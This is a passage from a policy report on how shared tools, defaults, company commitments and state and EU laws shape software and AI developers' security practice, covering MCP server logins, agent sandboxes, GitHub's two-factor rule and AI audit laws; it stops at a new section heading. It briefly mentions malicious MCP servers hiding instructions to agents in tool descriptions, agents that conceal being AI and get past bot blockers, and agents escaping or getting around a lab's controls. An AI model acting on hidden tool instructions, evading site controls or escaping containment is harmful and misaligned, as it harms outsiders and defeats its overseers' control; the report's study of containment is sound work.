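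They didn't get every company to act. In the same August report, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for free detection tools from thirteen providers that seemed large enough to fall under California's law. Seven providers had no dedicated public tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator. The providers had known about this duty for almost two years, and the legislature had already given them seven extra months.

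The September test came too early to judge either law, since existing AI tools had until December to meet the EU's marking duty and California's rules for platforms hadn't begun. Repeating the test after 1 January 2027 would be a better check on California's rules. The files would need credentials that a free checker accepts, and the testers would have to download the files after posting them to see which platforms had kept the credentials.

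## What software and AI developers do with shared tools, defaults and guidance

Voluntary designs change what developers do, but developers adopt the parts that save them work far more readily than the parts that protect other people. Programmers have copied free example code into well over a hundred thousand phone apps. A free standard for connecting AI agents to outside services came into use in most of the leading agents in little more than a year. In both cases, insecure code or settings spread along with the useful parts. Security steps became nearly universal only where a company that controlled access built them in or required them.

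The pressure on developers ranges from a page of advice to the threat of losing an account. Researchers have studied different people and products at each level of pressure, so a higher adoption rate under stronger pressure doesn't prove that the pressure caused it.

### Advice and example code

Google publishes official documentation for Android developers, but many look for help elsewhere. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) emailed 50,000 developers from Google's app store, and 295 completed their survey. For most problems, these developers turned to search engines and Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and post code. Most of those who had looked up encryption or security certificates said they had handled these much like any other programming problem.

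The researchers then ran an experiment to see whether the source of help affects the security of the code. They gave 54 people with some Android experience, 89% of them students, four programming tasks and 20 to 30 minutes for each. Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution, and all the sources contained a secure answer. The instructions didn't mention security, although two of the tasks implied that it mattered (storing a user's login name and password on the phone, and setting up an encrypted connection).

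The researchers, not the participants, decided who could use which source. The published percentages imply the number of attempts in each group.

| Allowed to use | Attempts | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 52 | 21 (40%) | 18 | 3 |
| Two books | 56 | 37 (66%) | 27 | 10 |
| Anything online, plus the books | 56 | 29 (52%) | 19 | 10 |
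| Stack Overflow | 52 | 35 (67%) | 18 | 17 |

Nearly half of the working code from the Stack Overflow group was insecure, compared with a seventh of the working code from the documentation group. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. But the two groups made the same number of attempts and produced the same number of secure, working solutions. The documentation group wrote less insecure code largely because it finished fewer tasks.

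Employers won't accept an unfinished feature for long, so the participants who could use any resource are probably the best guide to what happens at work. They read the official documentation for a while, then often pasted code from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. The group given a book wrote the most secure solutions, which suggests that guidance can help if people can also finish the job with it. The 14 participants who had worked as programmers finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their code was no more secure.

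Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, collected 4,019 security-related pieces of Android code from Stack Overflow. They labelled some by hand as secure or insecure, trained a program to classify the rest, and searched for copies in 1.3 million apps from Google's store. They found copies in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those, or about 197,000 apps, contained at least one insecure piece.

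Only 1,161 of the 4,019 pieces of code were insecure, yet nearly every app that contained any of the code had at least one insecure piece. Perhaps most apps copied several pieces, or a few of the insecure ones were especially popular. The study can't show that these apps would have been safer without copying, because their developers might have written equally insecure code. Some of the insecure code may also have been harmless where it was used, since the same functions can protect a password or just organise data.

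Developers treat popular example code as an unofficial reference implementation, whether or not its author intended that. A company that publishes a secure design can therefore expect developers to copy it if it is at least as easy to use as the insecure code they would otherwise find. They are much more likely to miss a warning in the documentation.

Advice may work better when it appears while the developer is writing the code. *A Stitch in Time*, by Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues, notes that many Android developers write insecure apps despite the official advice. The researchers built FixDroid, a plug-in for a code editor, and tested it with students and professionals. Developers with little security experience produced code with significantly fewer security problems when they had the plug-in. The plug-in didn't disrupt their normal work, which matters because nobody had to use it.

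### What AI companies promised the White House

Many AI companies have also signed on to public guidance. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, report what the models can and can't do, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

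In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. NVIDIA scored 50%.

Companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. They also all got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave officials direct access to their models.

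The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the average can't be that high if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks, as the same section reports.)

These scores measure disclosure, which can be a poor guide to practice. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, gets a zero. Wang and colleagues point out that the companies hadn't promised to publish most of this information.

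A high score can be just as misleading. Fourteen companies got the top score for marking AI-made media, some because they didn't make images or audio. Google and Meta, which do make such media, also got the top score. Ten months after the scoring period ended, Indicator's testers found that both regularly failed to label media from their own AI tools.

The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Signing early may have made a difference, but companies whose practices already matched the commitments may also have been more willing to sign. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report about six months after making a promise, saying what they did to keep it. The report would be most useful if it separated new measures from those the company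 already had.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their central element is a framework that sets out how a company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such frameworks are. It found references to a safety framework for 15 of 30 prominent AI agents, and no documentation of one for ten. These figures don't measure whether companies kept the Seoul promises, since the index includes agents from companies that didn't sign them, and a company can publish a framework without following it.

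### Transparency that companies can withdraw

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on 100 tests of what they publish about matters such as training data, risks and how their models are used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, reports that it fell to 41.

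Part of the fall comes from changes in scoring. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several tests stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each. But six companies from the previous edition also lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

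Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. It still had one of the three highest scores, so even a company that discloses a lot can stop disclosing a particular fact when no law requires it to.

The earlier rise shows that public attention can work for a time. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying only on what was already public. On average, the companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 tests. They did change their behaviour, but only in what they disclosed, and the researchers had to correspond with them for months to get that information.

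The three companies with the highest scores in 2025, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be asking for this information, much as they seem to have done with connected devices in Britain. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

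### A shared protocol for AI agents

A free tool helps developers more than a published promise does, because it saves them some of the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard that gives AI agents a common way to use outside services, such as a calendar, a customer database or a payment system. The service's owner runs an MCP server, a program that offers a set of tools, and any agent that supports the standard can connect to it.

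Developers adopted MCP quickly. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues supported it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects in six online marketplaces, but over half were abandoned or of little value, so the total overstates real use of the standard.

A server that can reach someone's private records has to check who is asking for them. The first version of MCP had no mandatory rules for this check. In March 2025 Anthropic revised the specification to require OAuth for logins over the internet. OAuth is an older standard that lets a person give one program limited access to their account on another service without revealing the password.

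*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find 7,973 working servers, then checked how each handled logins.

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 41% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29% |

Fewer than a third of the servers used the method in the specification, and two in five let any program use their tools. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was an internal company system that its owner had left open by mistake. Anyone who connected could read more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

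The search also missed servers on private networks, which outsiders can't reach. Companies may protect those servers better because the data on them is more valuable, or worse because they assume the network itself keeps intruders out.

A server can also use OAuth badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found 325 security flaws, with at least one in every server. For example, 81 servers didn't require a protection that stops a thief from using a stolen login code, or accepted a weakened form of it. The 119 aren't a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers that let outsiders register, and they left out many with strict company access controls. Even so, the results show that a server can't be assumed secure just because it uses OAuth.

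The researchers think many developers did the minimum needed to make the connection work and left out the security checks. This would explain why MCP itself spread much faster than its login rules. A developer notices at once if an agent can't connect to a server, but may never notice that the server also accepts connections from strangers.

### How one fault reaches many products

The most common flaw in the 119 servers came from automatic registration, a feature they all shared. There are too many kinds of agent for a server's owner to approve each in advance, so an extension to OAuth lets new programs register themselves. The specification first recommended this extension and later kept it mainly as a fallback. 114 of the servers accepted anonymous registrations without checking where login codes would be sent, which an attacker could use to take over a victim's session.

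Zhou and colleagues believe that developers often choose automatic registration because ready-made OAuth software already includes it, and then fail to add restrictions. Developers at different companies made this same mistake, which accounts for seven of the nine flaws that Zhou's team got listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

The home cameras that the Mirai malware hijacked had a similar fault. Their makers shipped them with default passwords and left buyers to change them. When a component is safe only after the customer changes it, many of the products that contain it will be unsafe.

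A shared design can also spread fixes, as when MediaTek's engineers fixed a bug in its phone platform for everyone using it. But MCP servers belong to thousands of separate owners who have to make each change themselves, so correcting the specification doesn't correct existing servers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that an older method of connecting to servers was still widely used after the specification had dropped it, while adoption of its replacement had reached only 27.9%.

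### What agent developers disclose about containment

The AI Agent Index is the broadest survey of whether developers contain their agents. It covers only what the developers of 30 widely used, general-purpose agents had made public by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for answers to eight safety questions about each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240.

They found documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation for only nine of the 30 agents, mainly coding tools and agents that operate a web browser. For another nine, they found no documented technical safeguards against harmful actions. Developers had published results of their own safety tests for five agents, and the index lists outside testing for three. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with an answer to all eight questions.

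A blank means only that the researchers found nothing public. They didn't test any agents, so some of the other 21 may run in good sandboxes. Developers with good sandboxes could easily have mentioned them during the four weeks they were given to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

More than twice as many agents had documented support for MCP as had a documented sandbox. Some of that gap probably reflects what companies choose to advertise, because customers look for compatibility. But companies would also be more eager to adopt MCP, because it makes an agent more useful to its buyer, while much of the benefit of a sandbox can go to people other than the buyer.

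The index has a clearer example of a design that mainly helps outsiders. A published internet standard lets an agent digitally sign each request it sends to a website, so that the site can check where the request came from. Of the 30 agents, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent used it. A site that suffers damage would know which company to contact, though the signature doesn't show that the agent is inside a sandbox.

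The developers of seven agents published stable details that websites can use to recognise them. Six others presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past systems that block automated visitors. Under an old voluntary convention, a site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay out of certain pages. Agents that carry out tasks for a user often ignore it. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that such an agent works like a human assistant and so needn't follow rules for crawlers.

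These choices make commercial sense. An agent that hides that it is an AI can complete more tasks for its user, and the websites it visits aren't its developer's customers.

### Logins that the platform provides

A default protection takes less work for a developer to adopt than an optional tool, because it is already on. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) compared MCP servers hosted on Smithery, a commercial platform, with servers that their owners ran elsewhere. Smithery puts its own OAuth login in front of the servers it hosts. Of the 179 servers contacted from two public directories in June 2025, 76 responded.

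| Servers that responded | Required a login | Open to anyone | Failed during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 on Smithery | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 hosted elsewhere | 10 | 7 | 3 |

With the failures left out, every server on Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of 17 elsewhere. The sample is small, and Sohail warns that it can't show cause. People who choose Smithery might be more likely to set up a login themselves. But the platform's gateway is a simple explanation, since the owners didn't have to do anything. If owners can't switch the login off, it is closer to a requirement than a default.

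Only 9% of the servers in Sohail's study were open to anyone, compared with 41% in the much larger survey by Zhou and colleagues. Sohail used directories where people advertise their servers, and most of the servers that responded were on Smithery. Zhou and colleagues searched the wider internet, where they also found abandoned experiments and servers never meant to be public.

The login requirement on Smithery's servers also makes safety checks harder. A malicious server can hide instructions to an agent in its tool descriptions, and an automated scanner can detect them only if it can read those descriptions. In this study, logins kept the scanner out of 63 of the 76 servers. It found nothing malicious on the seven open ones, but seven is too few to draw conclusions about the rest. A platform that requires logins could solve this by scanning the tools itself or by giving independent inspectors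 access.

Companies that sell software for building agents often leave protection to their customers. According to Staufer and colleagues, seven of the 13 agents for business use had documented options for setting up safeguards but no sandbox or other containment. HubSpot, which makes marketing and sales software, has a safer default for its Breeze agents, which need a person's approval before they act unless the customer changes the setting. But agents that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without approval. Approval would matter most for these agents because nobody may be watching them.

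Sohail, Zhou and colleagues, and Staufer and colleagues all recorded what developers had already done. None of them gave a safety design to some developers and not others, as Acar and colleagues did with sources of help. In a similar experiment, researchers could ask two groups of programmers to build an agent, offer only one group a containment platform, and not mention safety to either. They could then check how many programmers used the platform and how many of the finished agents stayed within sensible limits.

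### GitHub's two-factor requirement

GitHub has used all these kinds of pressure, from advice to a requirement. Millions of developers publish code on the site, and other people build that code into their own products. An attacker who steals one developer's password could slip malicious code into software that thousands of companies use. Two-factor authentication makes this harder by requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the developer's phone.

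For years GitHub offered two-factor login as an option. It published instructions and, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*, gave the maintainers of critical projects security keys, which are small devices that prove who is logging in. Yet in May 2022 only 16.5% of its active users had turned on two-factor login, according to Tech Newsday's *GitHub Issues Compulsory 2FA Transition For Developers* (2022). Most of the others presumably didn't think it was worth the small daily nuisance, since a stolen account mainly harms the people who use the code.

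That month GitHub announced that everyone who contributes code would have to use two-factor login by the end of 2023. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) describes how the company enforced the rule. Starting in March 2023, it notified developers in successive groups and gave each developer 45 days to comply. GitHub sent reminders during that time but changed nothing else. After the deadline, developers could delay for up to a week before GitHub limited their access.

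GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had complied by April 2024. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 16.5%, which covers all active users rather than only those GitHub had told to enrol.

GitHub also reports a more modest result, a 54% increase in two-factor login among all active contributors. If that is a relative increase, and contributors started at about the same rate as active users, the share using it would have risen from 16.5% to about 25%. The starting rate may well have been higher, because people who contribute code probably care more about their accounts than people who only browse. But the calculation shows how a rule can work on almost everyone it applies to, even when it does not apply to many people.

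The requirement is very probably the main reason the notified developers enrolled. They had been free to enrol for years, but after GitHub's deadline they couldn't work normally unless they did. GitHub could measure the effect more precisely by comparing the first groups it notified with those it had not yet notified. The enrolment figures don't show how many account thefts the rule prevented.

Good tools made the requirement easier to enforce. GitHub says that requests for help with two-factor login fell overall, and credits research with users, better design and improvements in its support process. With a confusing system, the same deadline could have locked thousands of honest developers out of their projects, and GitHub might have had to relax or drop the requirement. The rule also seems to have led developers to choose better login methods, since GitHub reports that they moved to more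 secure ones such as passkeys, which replace the password with a key stored on a device.

GitHub used a narrower rule for npm, a registry it owns from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript components called packages. In February 2022, it made two-factor login compulsory for the maintainers of the 100 most popular packages. By May, about 88% of them had turned it on, compared with 6.44% of all npm users. Some of that difference would have existed without the rule, because people who maintain very popular packages have more reason to worry about attackers. PyPI and RubyGems, the main registries for Python and Ruby, have since raised their requirements too.

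By December 2022, npm's rule covered anyone who maintained a package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependent packages, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022). GitHub set the threshold by how many people a stolen account could hurt, so the rule didn't apply to someone with a small hobby project. A rule for AI agents could likewise start with the developers whose agents could do the most damage to outsiders, although that damage is much harder to measure than downloads.

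## Laws that build on industry designs

Because GitHub owned its site, it could lock out developers who ignored its login rule. A legislature can also push companies to adopt a design it didn't write, by rewarding those that follow it or penalising those that don't. Britain's device law lets manufacturers meet their duties by following a European standard, and California's labelling law relies on the industry to supply a standard.

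| Arrangement | Who writes the technical content | Who checks | What a company gains or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour (Ohio) | Standards bodies and government agencies | A court, after something goes wrong | A defence against lawsuits |
| Presumption of conformity (EU) | European standards bodies | Usually the company, then the authorities | An easier way to show compliance; fines for breaking the law |
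| Optional verification (California) | The verifier, under state criteria | The verifier | Evidence for use in court; no penalty for abstaining |
| Compulsory audit (Illinois) | The AI developer | An outside auditor that the developer hires | Civil penalties |
| Regulatory market (a proposal) | Licensed private regulators | The private regulator, which the government oversees | Permission to operate |
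| Purchasing or insurance condition | The buyer or insurer | The buyer, the insurer or an assessor | A contract or insurance cover |

### A defence for companies that follow a framework

In 2018 Ohio created a safe harbour for companies sued over data breaches. A company accused of failing to take reasonable security measures can defeat the claim by proving that it followed a recognised security framework. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the company must have a written security programme, comply with it, and keep it reasonably close to one of six general frameworks. Three of the six come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and guidance.

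Companies that already fall under certain federal security rules, such as hospitals, can qualify by following those rules instead. For breaches of payment card data, a company has to meet the card industry's own standard as well as one of the six frameworks, according to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, a university analysis of the law. The programme can also vary with the company's size and resources.

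When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Ohio's legislators therefore don't have to amend the law whenever security practice changes, which partly answers the complaint that engineers move faster than lawmakers. They have also let outside bodies decide much of what a company must do to qualify for the defence.

Nobody approves a company's programme in advance, so the company has to prove in court that it conformed. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that this may be difficult because many of the frameworks have no standard certification process. The defence also covers only tort claims, which are claims for wrongful harm, so a business customer could still sue for breach of contract.

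A safe harbour can't be worth more to a company than the liability it removes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects lawsuits to cost it 10 a year, and that following a framework would cost 6 a year and halve the number of breaches. Without a safe harbour, the framework saves the company 5, which is less than it costs. With a safe harbour, the company also escapes the remaining 5, so it saves 10 and adopts the framework. But if it expected lawsuits to cost only 2, it wouldn't adopt the framework even with complete protection.

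That is a problem for AI agents, because outsiders may rarely be able to recover their losses from the developer. A safe harbour for containment would work best alongside stronger liability for companies that don't contain their agents. But if a company would have adopted the framework anyway, the safe harbour's only effect is that victims of the company's remaining breaches lose their claims.

The conditions for legal protection matter too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. Ohio protects a company only if it follows its security programme, while the Illinois bill would apparently protect a developer that was merely careless, as long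 as it had published the required documents. Whether the bill has advanced is unconfirmed.

### Texas and the question of evidence

Texas's AI law, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as unlawfully discriminating against people or inciting them to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

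The law's safe harbour refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide first published in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company following it assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where they arise, tests for them, and decides what to do about them. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. Under the Texas law, a company that substantially complies with that profile, or with another recognised framework, isn't liable for a violation it discovers through its own internal review.

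This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations, much as the FAA's leniency gives pilots a reason to report mistakes. But most of the Texas bans depend on what the developer intended. A lab whose agents escape by accident would probably not have broken those bans, so it would have little use for the defence.

It is not known whether either state's safe harbour has changed how companies behave. Ohio's is old enough to study, but companies seldom publish which framework they follow, and many lawsuits settle before a court examines the defence. A researcher could compare breaches in Ohio and neighbouring states before and after 2018. Large companies would make the comparison less clear, since they usually run one security programme for the whole country.

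A safe harbour for one particular technology may persuade companies to buy it without making them safer, especially if their staff can get around it. Many American states have such a safe harbour for encryption, excusing companies from telling people about a breach if the stolen data were encrypted. But Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and losses through internal fraud and missing computers rose.

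### When meeting a standard counts as compliance

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. It states these requirements in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate, robust and secure. Under Article 40, a system that meets an official harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

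The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a harmonised standard. Their committees, which draw heavily on experts from industry, draft a text and put it out for comment. The Commission then decides whether to list the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies only once the standard is listed. A company can ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but then it has to argue its case without the presumption.

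Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessor unless their provider has applied harmonised standards in full. Following the standards can therefore spare a company an outside assessment as well as the need to argue that its system complies.

The standards, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025, are far behind schedule. Companies complained that they couldn't prepare for duties whose technical details weren't settled, and the EU has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Any law that relies on industry to fill in the details risks such delays, because companies that dislike the law may have little reason to hurry. If the standards don't arrive or aren't good enough, the AI Act lets the Commission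 adopt its own technical specifications.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have a separate code of practice. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply with the AI Act until a harmonised standard exists, but the code doesn't carry the presumption of compliance that such a standard would. Meta declined to sign, but developers that don't sign still have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

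The code may also gain legal force in places that had no part in writing it. Under the Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article that provides for these codes.

Companies that use NVIDIA's OpenShell don't get a presumption of conformity, however well it works, because it isn't a harmonised standard. If a future standard required companies to isolate their agents, they might use OpenShell to meet that requirement.

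### California's verifiers and auditors

Two California laws signed on 9 September 2026 deal with the people who check AI systems. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide what an auditor must do to qualify (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

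Applicants propose their own tests, measures and methods, and the agency judges the applicants against its criteria. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies when it sets those criteria. It must also develop procedures for suspending verifiers, and these procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The company under assessment can pay its verifier a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

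No company has to hire one of these verifiers. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the arrangement a voluntary framework. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit might help persuade a court that the company was careful.

The bill originally offered companies much more. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm from AI that a state-designated private body had certified, according to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). An early summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a somewhat weaker protection, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators removed both the protection and the certification scheme. By January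 2026 the bill instead proposed a new state commission, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Legislators later dropped that proposal too.

The final law is fairer to victims than the original bill, but it gives companies much less reason to take part. A developer with a good safety record might hire a verifier to impress customers, but one with something to hide can decline.

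The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must first register with the Government Operations Agency. Auditors can't have interests that would impair their independence or audit their own work. For example, a consultancy that set up a company's OpenShell policies couldn't later certify that those policies were adequate. The agency can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register.

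Legislators relaxed the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from doing so for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars the individuals on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it. An auditor who wants a well-paid job at an AI lab could therefore audit the lab leniently and apply the day after finishing.

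The audit report goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must still disclose its limits, including any evidence or systems the auditor couldn't see.

According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of the law premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber warned that a register without standards would encourage poor audits. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until better standards exist, the public will be able to identify auditors from the register but learn little from it about the quality of their audits.

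### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that its model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models and the danger that a model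 used inside the company gets around its controls.

Each year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

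Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why. This goes well beyond the White House Accord, which doesn't specify what the public will see.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework required. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for containment, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. But the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and publishing the framework lets outsiders criticise it if it is weak.

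A developer that skips the audit, fails to report a critical incident or violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The law gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place, so it isn't a safe harbour.

A developer can instead follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the document must set comparable rules for incident reports and require comparable outside audits. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework couldn't qualify, because it doesn't require audits. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to follow the federal document breaks Illinois law, even if the document is only guidance.

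### Regulatory markets and lenient verifiers

California has begun to vet AI auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but without vetting them first. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes doing both.

Under their proposal, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that show they can achieve that result, and every company in the industry must buy the services of one of them. The private regulators write the detailed rules and compete for customers. The government checks their results and withdraws the licence of any that fall short.

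Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety, and the regulators could hire engineers at salaries that a government agency can't match. One objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a lab has poor containment, and each of five regulators independently has a 20% chance of approving it. If the lab can apply to each until one approves, its chance of approval is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

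A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this danger is real and that governments can reduce it. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that the auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

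For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

Illinois and California ban audit fees that depend on the audit's result, but they let the company choose its auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat results suggest that a state should assign the auditors itself and repeat some of their tests. Illinois could pay for this with few administrative changes, since it already charges large developers for the cost of running the law.

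Hadfield and Clark would answer that the government can withdraw a lenient regulator's licence. That works if poor regulation soon leads to visibly worse results. Self-driving cars have enough accidents to reveal a bad regulator within a few years, but an AI lab might cut corners for a long time before a catastrophe. Until then, its regulator would look as good as a strict one, and cheaper. Counting escapes and near misses would give the government earlier evidence, if the labs reported them.

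### Government buyers and insurers

A government can also require a design in the products it buys. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards, but those instructions weren't specific to AI agents. It is unconfirmed whether any government contract yet requires a supplier to contain its AI agents.

The Pentagon's experience with computer security suggests how such a requirement might develop. Contractors that hold certain sensitive information have to follow a NIST publication, SP 800-171, which is also on Ohio's list. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. Reviews found that a number of them weren't doing what they had promised, and in November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a scheme that requires many contractors to use an outside assessor. The same could easily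 happen with containment, since a customer can't see how a supplier has configured its sandbox.

NIST is working on material that a contract could cite. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure AI agents, including how to limit and monitor their access, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. It has also been developing versions of SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls, for organisations that use agents. That catalogue is also on Ohio's list, so NIST's advice on agents could affect lawsuits as well as federal purchasing. How much of this work NIST has finished is unconfirmed.

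After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many insurers pushed companies towards better security by requiring two-factor login for cyber cover. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, now offers insurance linked to audits against its own standard for AI agents. It is unconfirmed whether the company or any other insurer requires a sandbox for cover.

Insurers may also decline to cover AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that uses one has no reason to care how its customer contains an agent. Insurers that do cover AI base their terms on the claims they expect to pay, so losses to strangers who can't successfully sue won't affect those terms much.

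Buyers and insurers probably have the most influence over whether ordinary firms contain their agents. They have less influence over a lab that tests its own models, because the lab may have no customer for the test and enough money to go without insurance.

### One laboratory under two laws

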